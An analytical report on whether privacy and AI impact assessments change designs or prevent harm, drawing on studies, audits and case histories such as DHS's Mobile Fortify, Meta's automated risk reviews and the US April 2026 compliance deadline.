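A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is about the people whose data an organization uses, so it should catch some of the harmful systems that counts of software defects leave out. Organizations have done more and more PIAs since the mid-1990s, and US federal agencies have had to do them since 2003, well before the GDPR. No other required review of data systems has such a long record, so if early review changes designs, the record of PIAs should contain evidence of it.

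### Many opinions, few measurements

In *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on privacy impact assessments (PIAs) in real use. They narrowed 746 search results to 45 studies, 30 of which contained original research. These relied on case studies, interviews and other qualitative methods, and only four used surveys. None was a controlled comparison of projects with and without a PIA, so the research cannot show how many designs would have been different without one, and it provides even less evidence about whether fewer people were harmed.

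Only one of the surveys had a representative sample. It went to the data protection authorities of the 27 EU countries, and 17 answered. But most of its questions were about opinions, and authorities that recommend privacy impact assessments probably think well of them.

The remaining evidence is a large collection of experiences, and they conflict. Some developers became more aware of privacy during a PIA and found better ways to handle personal data. Other practitioners say that staff fill in the form and then ignore it. One described clients who disliked the recommendations, and tense arguments over how to word the final report so that critics could make less use of it. Iwaya and colleagues found positive points in 43 of the 45 studies and negative ones in 39. At least 37 studies must therefore contain both, so these counts don't show whether PIAs change designs.

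More recently, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*. An adviser in the UK said they would stop a project that turned out to be high-risk as a whole, and a head of privacy in Poland said they block any activity whose risks are too high, but the paper gives no example of a project that either of them stopped. Five others said that organizations mostly do the assessment as an afterthought, when, as one put it, things are "more difficult to change". The interview guide included a question about whether an assessment had led to changes in the system, but the published results contain no count of the answers.

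Many of the interviewees also had trouble telling a good assessment from a bad one, and 12 of the 26 had no explicit standard for doing so. A privacy engineer in the US said it was very hard to know how accurate the answers in a PIA are without testing, and preferred threat modelling because PIAs "don't necessarily get to the real problem". Another interviewee said that if a screening form asks only whether a project uses personal data, a team can answer no and avoid the full assessment. It is harder to say no to a specific question about names or biometric data.

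Wairimu and colleagues found their interviewees through their own contacts and through referrals, so the interviewees probably take PIAs more seriously than most.

In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman studied engineers, other technologists and lawyers, and found that privacy barely figured in product design. Earlier interviews with chief privacy officers had given a much more favourable impression. Both accounts could be accurate, since a privacy officer knows what the policy says, while an engineer knows whether anyone mentioned it during design. A company where the two accounts differ widely would be a good candidate for symbolic compliance.

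### Two departments under one law

The closest thing to a natural experiment comes from the United States. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compared two federal departments that planned, at about the same time, to put radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips in travel documents. A machine can read these chips without touching the document.

Both departments were subject to the E-Government Act of 2002, which requires agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before they develop or buy technology that handles identifiable personal information. White House guidance requires the PIA to cover the threats to privacy, the alternatives, the safeguards, and the choices the agency made "as a result of performing the PIA".

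The State Department wanted a chip in US passports that would hold the details on the data page and a digital photo. Its published privacy impact assessment (PIA) was seven paragraphs long and did not mention RFID. Staff had been discussing "skimming", in which a stranger secretly reads the chip, since at least January 2003, but the department did not order tests until February 2005, several months after it finished the PIA. In the rule it proposed that month, it argued that the data did not need encryption because the chip held only what anyone could read on the page. The department overlooked that a stranger could read the chip through a coat pocket, without the holder showing anyone the passport.

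The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to put chips in the arrival and departure forms of foreign visitors at land borders, under its US-VISIT program. Bamberger and Mulligan describe two privacy impact assessments (PIAs) for the program, of eight and 33 pages, with charts of the threats and the safeguards against them. The department's privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, and the issues they raised influenced later PIAs and the design. The chip would hold only a number linked to the visitor's details in a DHS database. DHS did this work even though the guidance made PIAs optional when the data concerned foreigners.

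Both plans changed. After public criticism, the State Department added a shield to the passport's cover, a code that locks the chip, and encryption, and the launch came a year late. It never examined whether a radio chip was the right technology. DHS abandoned its chips in February 2007 because they did not serve their main purpose. GAO had pointed out that the system could not confirm that a visitor leaving the country was the same person who had entered it.

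Neither outcome clearly shows that PIAs work. The passport became safer because outsiders objected to the proposed rule, and the PIA had little to do with it. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process contributed greatly to the scrutiny that ended the DHS plan, but tests at five border crossings had also shown that the chips were unreliable, so DHS might have dropped them anyway. The comparison is better evidence of how much assessments under the same law can vary in quality.

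Completion rates would have been a misleading guide to the quality of either department's privacy impact assessments (PIAs). In the government's figures for 2006, the State Department reported complete PIAs for 151% of the systems that needed one, apparently because it had misunderstood the terms. The Department of Homeland Security produced better assessments but had one of the worst completion rates in the government. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, it lacked a proper PIA for 76% of its systems.

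### Why one department did better

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference to the standing of the privacy officer, the expertise of the staff, and scrutiny from outside.

When Congress created DHS, it required the department to appoint a privacy officer. The first, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, was respected in the profession and reported directly to the secretary, Tom Ridge. Kelly kept DHS and the White House from editing the office's PIAs, and spoke directly to Congress and the press, even when this made the department look bad. At the State Department, privacy was an extra duty for the assistant secretary for administration. Some of the civil servants who did the daily work were very experienced, but none had Kelly's authority.

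Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and other specialists, and put privacy staff inside the department's operating units. US-VISIT had its own privacy officer. Someone in that position can learn of a design choice while engineers are still debating it, whereas a central office may not know until the form arrives.

The outside scrutiny came from an advisory committee of privacy and security experts, mostly from companies and universities, which questioned DHS officials about their projects. This is the weakest of the three explanations for the quality of the PIAs. DHS announced the committee's first members in February 2005, so the committee could have influenced only later work, not the two US-VISIT assessments from 2004 that Bamberger and Mulligan describe.

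Even then, the DHS privacy committee was slow. In 2006 it published a draft report on using RFID chips in identity documents. A committee member wrote in the Cato Institute's *Should Government Identity Documents Use RFID* that the draft "poured cold water" on the idea. It dismayed DHS bureaus that planned to use the chips and companies that hoped to sell them, and that September the committee put off adopting it. By the time the committee finished the report, the government was already putting chips in passports, according to RFID Journal's *DHS Privacy Committee Finalizes Report on RFID IDs*.

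When Kelly left, the post was vacant for ten months. The next privacy officer had little experience of privacy policy beyond routine notices and requests for documents, and a new central policy office took authority away from the privacy office. Bamberger and Mulligan conclude that the privacy office's success had depended on particular people and circumstances. But some of that success may have lasted. In testimony to the Senate, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2008), an advocacy group, described DHS assessments as 25 to 35 pages long, while most of the State Department's were one or two. DHS had evidently not gone back to writing a few paragraphs, though a long assessment can still be a bad one.

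Two cases are too few to show which of the three causes mattered most. DHS was also a new department without settled habits, which probably made it easier for a privacy officer to gain influence. Some of the evidence comes from an interview with Kelly, who had a stake in the result.

### Assessments that came late or not at all

In the best-known case of a late assessment, the Royal Free, a hospital trust in London, did a privacy impact assessment only after the AI company DeepMind already had the records of about 1.6 million patients. The trust had given DeepMind the records in 2015 to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to sudden kidney damage. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found that the trust had failed to comply with data protection law.

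The regulator was not satisfied that the trust had needed to share so many records for a test. If the trust had done a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before the transfer, the assessor would have had to ask whether all those records were needed. The trust could then have sent fewer records, or invented ones, whereas after the transfer it could only explain what it had done. The regulator required a new PIA and an independent audit but did not fine the trust, and doctors went on using the app.

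Canada's privacy commissioner at the time, Jennifer Stoddart, had found the same problem a decade earlier, when her office audited the PIAs of federal departments in 2007. According to Iwaya and colleagues, she reported that some PIAs were done after the fact, or so late that changes were limited and costly. Another practitioner they cite says a PIA is of marginal use once an organization has fixed the design and spent most of the money. These accounts from people who saw assessments fail support the claim that timing matters, but they do not show that assessments done earlier succeeded.

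Agencies sometimes skip the assessment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, has spent over a decade using information requests and other means to make federal agencies do PIAs and publish them. EPIC's *APA Comments* describe a "consistent failure" to follow the law. EPIC looks for such failures, but official auditors find them too.

In 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that two of the department's agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, had not completed their required annual privacy assessments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOT Systems Missed Required Privacy Reviews* (2026). They missed the assessments because staff had left and the work was not a funded priority. Three years earlier, a breach at the department had exposed the data of 237,000 federal employees.

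Those were repeat assessments, so we can learn little from them about what happens when someone proposes a new system. But they do show how easily later checks on an early reviewer's conditions could lapse. The problem is not new at this department, which lacked a proper PIA for 17% of its systems in the 2006 figures.

### Meta's reviews, from people to software

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reviews products on a scale that few governments approach. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy agreement with the agency. A stricter order, which took effect in April 2020, requires Meta to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions. The order also requires an independent assessor to examine the whole program.

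In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the program, and that these posed substantial risks to the public. It proposed barring Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the program met the order's requirements. Meta called the move a political stunt. The allegation concerned the program as a whole, so it does not show how many products the reviews improved or how many harmful ones they let through.

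Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's risk assessments. That May, NPR obtained internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of them, according to OODA Loop's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks it had to address before launch. A critic quoted in OPB's copy of the NPR report, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), said that Meta would be less likely to prevent bad side effects "before they start causing problems in the world".

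Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would keep human experts for "novel and complex issues". Its products in the EU would still go through a separate process, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. The 90% figure is consistent with Meta's reply if nine in ten reviews really are low-risk. But the documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people, where a "low-risk" label deserves more suspicion.

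Rob Sherman, a privacy executive at Meta, confirmed part of the report in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sherman said that Meta had looked for decisions it could write down in advance so that staff would not have to remember them. The example was a set of human-written rules for deleting data. Software is well suited to this because it can apply the rules consistently. It is likely to be less useful against a danger that nobody has written a rule for, and a team that has not noticed the danger will not mention it in a questionnaire.

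A change in who can delay launches could matter more than the automation. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites a report by the news site The Information that privacy teams might lose authority over those decisions. Without that authority, they could still review a product but could not hold up its launch.

In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk division and replacing some of the work with technology. The following March, Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, described the company's use of AI in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). He wrote that in most cases AI does "a first pass" while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on difficult cases. The software also fills in documents in advance and scans proposals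 and code for problems before a product reaches testing. He promises "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures on how many products changed or how often the experts overruled the software.

Protti puts the number of reviews at tens of thousands a year. Even 20,000 would mean about 80 every working day, so their effect depends heavily on how closely the experts check each one. Filling in the form automatically also removes one of the more plausible benefits of a PIA, that a developer has to stop and justify using someone's data. But if the software finds a problem while a developer is still writing the code, it may prompt a change that a human reviewer would have asked for too late. Meta could settle the matter by publishing how often each kind of review led to a change.

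### When an assessment has some effect

The White House guidance of 2003 contains a useful test, which is whether an agency can name the choices it made as a result of the PIA. The State Department's passport assessment could hardly have passed, because it identified no risks to respond to. An assessment can pass only if the team can still choose between designs. The department can decide whether a chip holds a number or a person's details only until the chips are in the passports, and a hospital can decide whether to send every record or a small sample only until the records have left.

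Someone also has to be able to delay the project, or at least make it awkward to continue. At one Brazilian organization in the interviews by Wairimu and colleagues, any high risk that a team cannot reduce in time goes to senior leaders, who must formally accept it. An executive who has to sign may ask for changes first, though this doesn't guarantee a safer product. At another, projects can go ahead while staff are still working on the safeguards, if the organization temporarily accepts the risk and keeps a record. That is sensible for small risks, but it could mean the safeguards are never finished.

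Follow-up on safeguards is often missing. Eleven of the interviewees discussed how they find out whether the safeguards have been put in place. Six said they followed up, and four had little or no view of whether this happened or no part in it. The eleventh, a Dutch adviser, had a stronger method. This adviser assesses cloud providers for many organizations at once and uses the organizations' combined bargaining power to obtain audit rights. Independent auditors can then check, for example, whether a provider deletes data when it said it would.

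Outsiders rarely see privacy assessments, so they can rarely check whether one changed anything. Of the 21 interviewees who discussed publishing data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), ten said that organizations do not publish them, and only five reported publishing them. A published DPIA is usually the final version, so readers still cannot compare it with the original proposal.

This record is also hard to apply to AI. Privacy reviewers can most easily get a system to collect less data, which protects people from leaks and misuse. But collecting less data does not make a ranking of benefit claims fairer, and it can leave an office without the data it needs to check who waits longest. Wairimu and colleagues asked their interviewees how they handle such conflicts, including when collecting less data makes a model less accurate or less fair. Only nine of the 25 who answered said they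 assess these trade-offs.

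## Whether governments carry out the AI assessments they require

Agencies still skip some privacy assessments, even though they have had decades to get used to them. Most government rules on assessing AI are only a few years old, and auditors have only recently begun to check whether agencies follow them. These audits are most useful for setting an upper limit on the good the rules have done so far, because a skipped assessment can't prevent harm and one finished after launch can at best cut it short.

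### Two audits and two lists

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organizations about the AI systems they were using or had used. The organizations listed 433 systems and said they had not weighed the risks of more than half of them against the opportunities. Only 5% of the systems were in the government's public Algorithm Register.

Much of this AI was modest. About two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text, and 88% of the organizations used no more than three systems. Few people would insist on a formal risk assessment for a tool that blacks out names in documents. About 167 systems were still experiments, but that is a poor reason to skip an early review, which should happen at about the time an experiment starts. Even if none of the experiments had been assessed, at least 50 of the unassessed systems were past the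 experimental stage, assuming "more than half" means at least 217 of the 433.

The organizations rated most of their systems as "minimal risk". The Court of Audit concluded that the organizations have an incentive to give low ratings, because high-risk systems will have to meet extra conditions under EU rules. It relied on what the organizations reported, so it could not determine how many ratings were wrong.

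The Australian National Audit Office examined a single agency in much more detail. Its audit, published in 2025, covered how the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) designs, approves and monitors its AI. The ATO had 43 models of its own in production in May 2024. In August, 74% of its models in production lacked a completed data ethics assessment, which the ATO's own data ethics framework required. That is about 32 models if the total had not changed since May. The national AI policy took effect only in September 2024, so the figure does not measure compliance with that policy.

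So at most about 11 of the 43 models could have benefited fully from the assessment. Some of the others may have benefited partly, because even an unfinished assessment can lead someone to change a design.

The auditors also went through the records of the 14 models that the ATO had deployed since July 2023. Staff had largely written down what problem each model was meant to solve and who was responsible for what. The gaps were in risk management and in the assessment of ethics, privacy, security and the law. In other words, staff mostly did the parts of planning that a project needs anyway and neglected the parts that might have slowed it down. (The auditors do not draw this conclusion, and a project team might say that nobody had told it clearly what to do, since the ATO had no specific policy for designing AI models.)

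The auditors also found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the same 14 models, even though the ATO prides itself on its data governance. This weakens the case for relying on monitoring rather than early review. The ATO agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including one to complete the ethics assessments for models already in production, and planned to have an agency-wide approach to monitoring by December 2026.

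In Canada, anyone can attempt a rough audit by comparing two public lists. The federal AI register, launched in November 2025, started with more than 400 systems, while departments had published only a few dozen AIAs. However, the directive requires an AIA only for systems that make or support decisions about people outside the government. The register also covers internal tools, such as translation software, and systems still in development, whose AIAs are not yet due for release. The gap between the lists therefore doesn't show that departments skipped most of the required assessments. Measuring the real shortfall would mean identifying the systems in production that make or support such decisions, then looking for each one's AIA.

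### The American deadline

The US deadline of 3 April 2026 is a harder test, because agencies could not meet it by promising to improve. By that date, they had to have the required practices in place for each high-impact use of AI or stop that use. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. The Trump administration gave agencies a year's notice, and the Biden administration had asked for much the same practices in March 2024.

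The deadline tests whether a government will stop using an AI system because its assessment is missing. It doesn't test early review, because most of the tools were already in use. Even full compliance would have meant that agencies had caught up on overdue work.

Reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had posted no update by then. It published one in July, more than three months late, which FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares with the January version. Together, the two articles cover five kinds of outcome:

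| Outcome | Example | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|
| Practices completed | Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses | Depends on the quality of the work behind the entries |
| Use paused or retired | Homeland Security retired a score for predicting who would abscond | People no longer receive the score |
| Use returned to pilot status | Homeland Security relabelled a licence-plate tool | Unknown |
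| Use reclassified as not high-impact | Energy reclassified two Copilot assistants | Probably none |
| Work still unfinished | The Environmental Protection Agency had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use | None yet |

Veterans Affairs did the most visible work, filling in nine fields for each of its 90 high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. If those four were the only ones to drop out, about 96% of its deployed high-impact uses stayed in service with their paperwork complete.

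The rule was meant to produce this outcome, which may have made some patients safer. But the entries are the department's description of its own work, and such descriptions are not always reliable. NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as not completed. There was no information about an appeal process for the State Department's two remaining high-impact uses.

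The Department of Labor also reported full compliance. A spokesperson said that it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the standards. The spokesperson named no tools, and Labor's earlier inventory had no risk levels, so outsiders can't tell whether the department stopped any dangerous uses. Its new inventory has one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from text.

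### Tools that agencies stopped using

The clearest reductions in risk should be among the tools that agencies retired. DHS retired four between January and July. One was the "Hurricane Score", which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since February 2019. It rated people from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while waiting outside detention for the outcome of their immigration case.

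*Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) explains that the score was based partly on how closely ICE was already supervising the person. Someone under tight supervision was likelier to get a high score, which could then justify even tighter supervision. A reviewer could have found this flaw in a list of the model's inputs, years before the deadline. If officers relied on the score, people are probably better off without it, but they had to wait seven years for its removal.

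It isn't clear that the deadline was the reason. An outside expert interviewed by FedScoop could only guess that the score had not helped ICE as intended. The deadline is slightly more likely to explain why ICE retired another tool, which used AI to score job applicants' résumés. ICE began using it in January 2026, while still working on the tests, the impact assessment and the independent review, and had retired it by July. Before then, NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé screener had sent recruits to offices without training. This may or may not have been the same tool, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). ICE might have retired the scoring tool because of the deadline, the bad press, or the end of a hiring drive.

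Retiring a tool can also make people less safe. The Coast Guard retired a high-impact tool for spotting people in distress in the water, which it had used since September 2024. If the tool worked and nothing replaced it, some of those people may now be harder to find. The fourth retired tool wrote source code and had never been deployed, so retiring it protected almost no one.

The Dutch audit is another reason not to count every retired system as a harm prevented. The organizations had switched off 141 systems, and they reported that 82 of these had worked as well as expected or better. They stopped using them for reasons such as lacking the staff to develop them further.

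The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of DHS, had used an assistant called AskTSA since December 2024 to sort travellers' questions for its staff. In July its entry was gone, with no explanation, so it is unclear whether TSA retired the assistant or only stopped listing it.

### Tools that changed category

Some agencies met the deadline by changing the tool's category so that the practices no longer applied, instead of completing the practices or stopping use of the tool.

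ICE did this with a tool that reads and analyses licence plates. DHS had listed the tool as operational since September 2025. The July inventory listed it as a pilot and left its risk management fields empty, where all of them had previously read "in-progress". Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, though agencies are still supposed to apply them where practicable. If ICE really limited the tool to a few places for a few months, fewer drivers are now exposed to its mistakes, but DHS gave no justification for the change, so outsiders can't tell whether ICE did. Pilots are also supposed to let people opt out, which is little help to drivers who don't know that a camera has read their plates.

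Reclassifying a use as not high-impact is simpler still. The Department of Energy did this with both of its deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These changes may well be correct, because an office assistant or a records system is not usually a principal basis for decisions about people's rights or safety. But reclassifying the tools presumably did not change how they worked, so it did not reduce whatever risk they carried.

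At DHS the reasons matter more, because many of its tools affect people whom the government may detain or deport. Under the White House memo, officials must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including many in law enforcement and those that identify people by their faces or fingerprints, but they may then decide that a particular tool doesn't meet the definition. In January 2026 DHS had 51 active uses that it classed as high-impact and 46 more that it had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not.

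One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE's outputs are limited to address data and are not a principal basis for any significant decision. It argued similarly for most of the 46 that the tool merely supports an officer's work. This is a correct reading of the memo if officers really do decide for themselves, but an address can determine which homes they visit. A Canadian department could not avoid an assessment this way, because Canada's directive also covers supporting tools.

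By July DHS had downgraded a few more AI uses. It justified downgrading a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud by saying that the tool is an advanced search function. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) gave no explanation for downgrading an app that lets travellers verify their own identity, and it erased the risk information it had already published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this possibly the most troubling entry, because CBP had done the work and then deleted the evidence.

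Agencies sometimes reclassify a tool upward. DHS moved one TSA screening tool, "Answer Engine", up to high-impact and published its risk practices, though it considered an appeal process not applicable. So officials don't use reclassification only to avoid work. But a high-impact rating adds months of work for a team, and one upgrade against several downgrades is about what one would expect from the Dutch auditors' warning.

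Agencies could also have asked for waivers, which they must report, but hardly any did. FedScoop describes one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department did not classify as high-impact. Waivers may be rare because few agencies needed them, but an agency that can change a tool's category also has little reason to ask for one.

Someone independent of the project could check these decisions. The AI governance policy of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, lets a senior official overrule a determination that a use is not high-impact. The same official can certify a pilot to go ahead without one or more of the minimum practices. How much protection this offers depends on how often the official overrules determinations and refuses to certify pilots.

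### Mobile Fortify

The most serious case at DHS is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that CBP developed for immigration agents. ICE agents use it to photograph the faces of people they meet in the field, and the app searches government databases for a match.

In February 2025, DHS's inspector general warned that the department needed to improve its governance of AI in 20 areas, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). One concern was that DHS's use of AI could infringe on people's safety and rights.

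Mobile Fortify did get an early screening. On 12 May 2025 DHS produced a privacy threshold analysis, a short review to decide whether the app needed a privacy impact assessment (PIA). The analysis established that it did, according to a letter to the department's chief privacy officer from EPIC (2025) and 24 other organizations. But the letter says privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided that existing documents were sufficient, including a PIA for an older enforcement database.

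That older PIA covered biometric data about people whom ICE was investigating or trying to deport, but agents can point Mobile Fortify at anyone. According to EPIC, the people who screened the app in the threshold analysis expected it to collect data on people regardless of citizenship, and expected the government to keep photos, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. So they knew about the feature that made the older PIA a bad fit.

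ICE and CBP began using the app that same month. In June the news site 404 Media revealed the app's existence, based on leaked emails, and in November the 25 organizations asked ICE to stop using facial recognition in the field. Their letter cites reports that ICE agents may treat a match as definitive proof of someone's immigration status, even when other evidence contradicts it. CBP and TSA check identity documents when there is a problem with a match. An impact assessment before launch could have made the same check a condition of ICE's use of the app.

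The letter is weaker as evidence of harm. It mentions a US citizen whom ICE, relying on biometric data, wrongly thought it could deport. But the news report it cites is from April 2025, before agents started using Mobile Fortify, so a different system was probably responsible. The rest of the argument relies on known error rates for facial recognition, which are higher for women, people of color and poor photos. Those are good reasons to expect mistakes, and an assessor could have used them in May 2025.

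In January 2026, eight months after launch, DHS classed the app as high-impact. It disclosed that ICE was still working on the AI impact assessment and had not yet identified the app's potential effects, FedScoop reports. ICE had also not finished its monitoring plans, and it had no adequate fail-safe and no way for people to appeal.

The April deadline should have forced a decision. When FedScoop surveyed agencies that month, it described the app as still in use, and DHS had published no update. A partial government shutdown had left much of DHS short of money for over 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse, because everyone had known the date for a year.

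In July DHS generally filled in the missing sections for its high-impact uses. FedScoop does not list Mobile Fortify among the uses that were retired, downgraded or returned to pilot status, so agents were most likely still using it. Its assessment may have been complete by then, but over a year late. The assessors were judging an app that agents had already used on the public for months after the deadline to comply with the rules or stop.

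DHS reviewed the app at about the right time, and the reviewers correctly identified that it needed a full assessment, but they accepted an old one instead. The lack of an early review therefore doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Outside groups learned about the technology from a leak. Twenty years earlier, the department's privacy office had consulted such groups about the chips in visitors' travel forms.

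Mobile Fortify was not the only system that DHS used before completing the paperwork. US Citizenship and Immigration Services has a tool that analyses the text of asylum applications and flags some for extra scrutiny. According to Mackler, an immigration lawyer who argues for stricter oversight, government records released through lawsuits show that the agency expanded the tool nationally before anyone had approved the legally required PIA.

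### What auditors found in autumn 2026

Six months after the deadline, official auditors began to publish results that did not depend on agencies' own statements.

In September, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, reported on its review of documents for five IRS uses of AI (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). One use had documents describing many testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documents. IRS staff said they did check whether their data were suitable but had not made documenting the checks a priority.

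Five cases are too few to say much about the IRS as a whole, and the staff may be right that they did the checks. But the rules require a review by someone who wasn't involved in development, and that person can't review an undocumented test.

In its reply, the IRS agreed to follow the White House requirements and promised to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact uses it had already deployed. Those assessments were due in April. Unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applied, the IRS should have stopped using the tools that lacked an assessment. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) also reports that the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some. Neither account indicates that the IRS stopped using any of them.

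The Small Business Administration's (SBA) inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact AI uses. The SBA was among the agencies that had reported no such uses in April, but without a process for identifying them, its report doesn't show that it had none.

The inspector general thought the SBA had at least one high-impact AI use. In January the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, and in July it said it was expanding that work. The pilot was not in the SBA's AI inventory, though agencies are supposed to list pilots. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that SBA managers told the auditors the tool was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. A fraud investigation is a significant event for a small business owner even if it ends well, though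 the managers could argue that an investigator makes the final decision. Michigan's experience with automated fraud accusations should have made them more careful. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*. FedScoop notes that the agency had deployed a machine-learning tool against loan fraud by 2021 and had since discontinued it. The tool could have been deployed and retired without ever appearing in a public inventory.

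Virginia is a more direct test of early review, because state agencies must enter their proposed AI uses in a registry and get approval from the state's IT agency, VITA. In *VITA Update 2025* (2025), the legislature's watchdog, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), called the registry out of date and incomplete. JLARC reported that the registry held over 180 uses at the end of October 2025, some approved and some not.

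JLARC also learned that some agencies had bypassed the approval process by not reporting their AI uses, and that others were unsure what they had to report. It based this on a small number of interviews and said it did not know how widespread the problem was. Route Fifty's *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (2025) reports that VITA responded that it was setting up a team to make its guidance more consistent.

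A year later, on 13 October 2026, the state watchdog JLARC concluded that Virginia was "falling short" in preparing for AI (Scott, 2026, *JLARC*). It found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risks (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*). That is surprising, because another state office, the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics, has a form called *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* that agencies are meant to complete before they buy or develop any AI system that handles personal information. The form is undated, so it may be newer than the audit. It may also have existed at the time without the agencies that needed it knowing about it.

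### Why a completion rate says little about harm

An agency can raise its completion rate without doing any more assessments. Suppose an agency has ten high-impact tools and has assessed six, a rate of 60%. If it reclassifies the other four as not high-impact, its rate rises to 100%, even though the same ten tools are still making the same mistakes. Returning the four to pilot status would have the same effect on the rate.

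The total number of tools is also uncertain. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, and that 65 of them were left out of public reporting because they were too sensitive or were research. GAO also found the IRS's own inventory incomplete. By Mackler's count, ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, and 23 of them were in the public inventory. The uses that agencies leave out are unlikely to be a random sample, because a tool that is too sensitive to list may be more dangerous than a typical one, and a research project is probably less dangerous.

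Missing assessments also don't all matter equally. An agency that assessed 95 of its 100 tools but skipped the five that help decide whom to detain could do much more damage than one that assessed only those five. Most of the Dutch systems whose risks weren't weighed may have been harmless. Of the 32 or so unassessed models at the ATO, some could affect nobody's tax bill and one could affect thousands.

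Counts of completed assessments would be more informative if inventories included completion dates. A typical inventory doesn't distinguish an assessment that staff finished before choosing a product from one they finished a year after launch, though only the first could have changed what the agency bought. ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, but the public inventory listed it as not yet deployed until July 2026, so anyone relying on the inventory would have mistaken a late assessment for an early one.

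None of these auditors compared harm between assessed and unassessed systems. In many agencies that would be hard, because it requires records of errors, complaints and reversed decisions for both groups, and agencies that skip the assessment often lack them. For 35% of the systems they were using, Dutch organizations did not know whether the system met expectations, in some cases because they had never set any goals. The ATO did not regularly monitor its models.

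## Whether reviewers can foresee harm from a proposal

Finishing an assessment on time protects nobody if staff can't tell what might go wrong. Foreseeing harm takes several abilities. Someone reviewing the claims-sorting tool might *list* a dozen possible harms, from leaked medical details to longer waits for people with poor English, but would then have to *rank* them by likelihood and severity. The hardest part is to *predict* which of them will occur if the office builds the tool.

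Most studies of AI assessments have measured only how well reviewers list possible harms. A list is not much use by itself. A reviewer who lists every harm ever blamed on AI will miss very little, but the list will look the same for every proposal, so it won't help the office decide which ones to refuse.

### What a form adds to the list

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested three existing impact assessment forms on 38 students in a university course on AI and society. The forms came from the Canadian government, the US government's council of chief information officers, and Microsoft. Students worked online in teams of three or four, each playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. In one 80-minute class, each team used one form to assess one of two imaginary products, both based on a lifelike video chatbot.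 One product would conduct first-round job interviews, and the other would do whatever its users wanted. The product descriptions were a paragraph long, to match what people know when a product is still an idea.

The students answered the same questions before and after. Half of them changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for the product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Some named problems that nobody in the class had listed beforehand, such as job losses, and more students than before suggested ways to reduce the harm.

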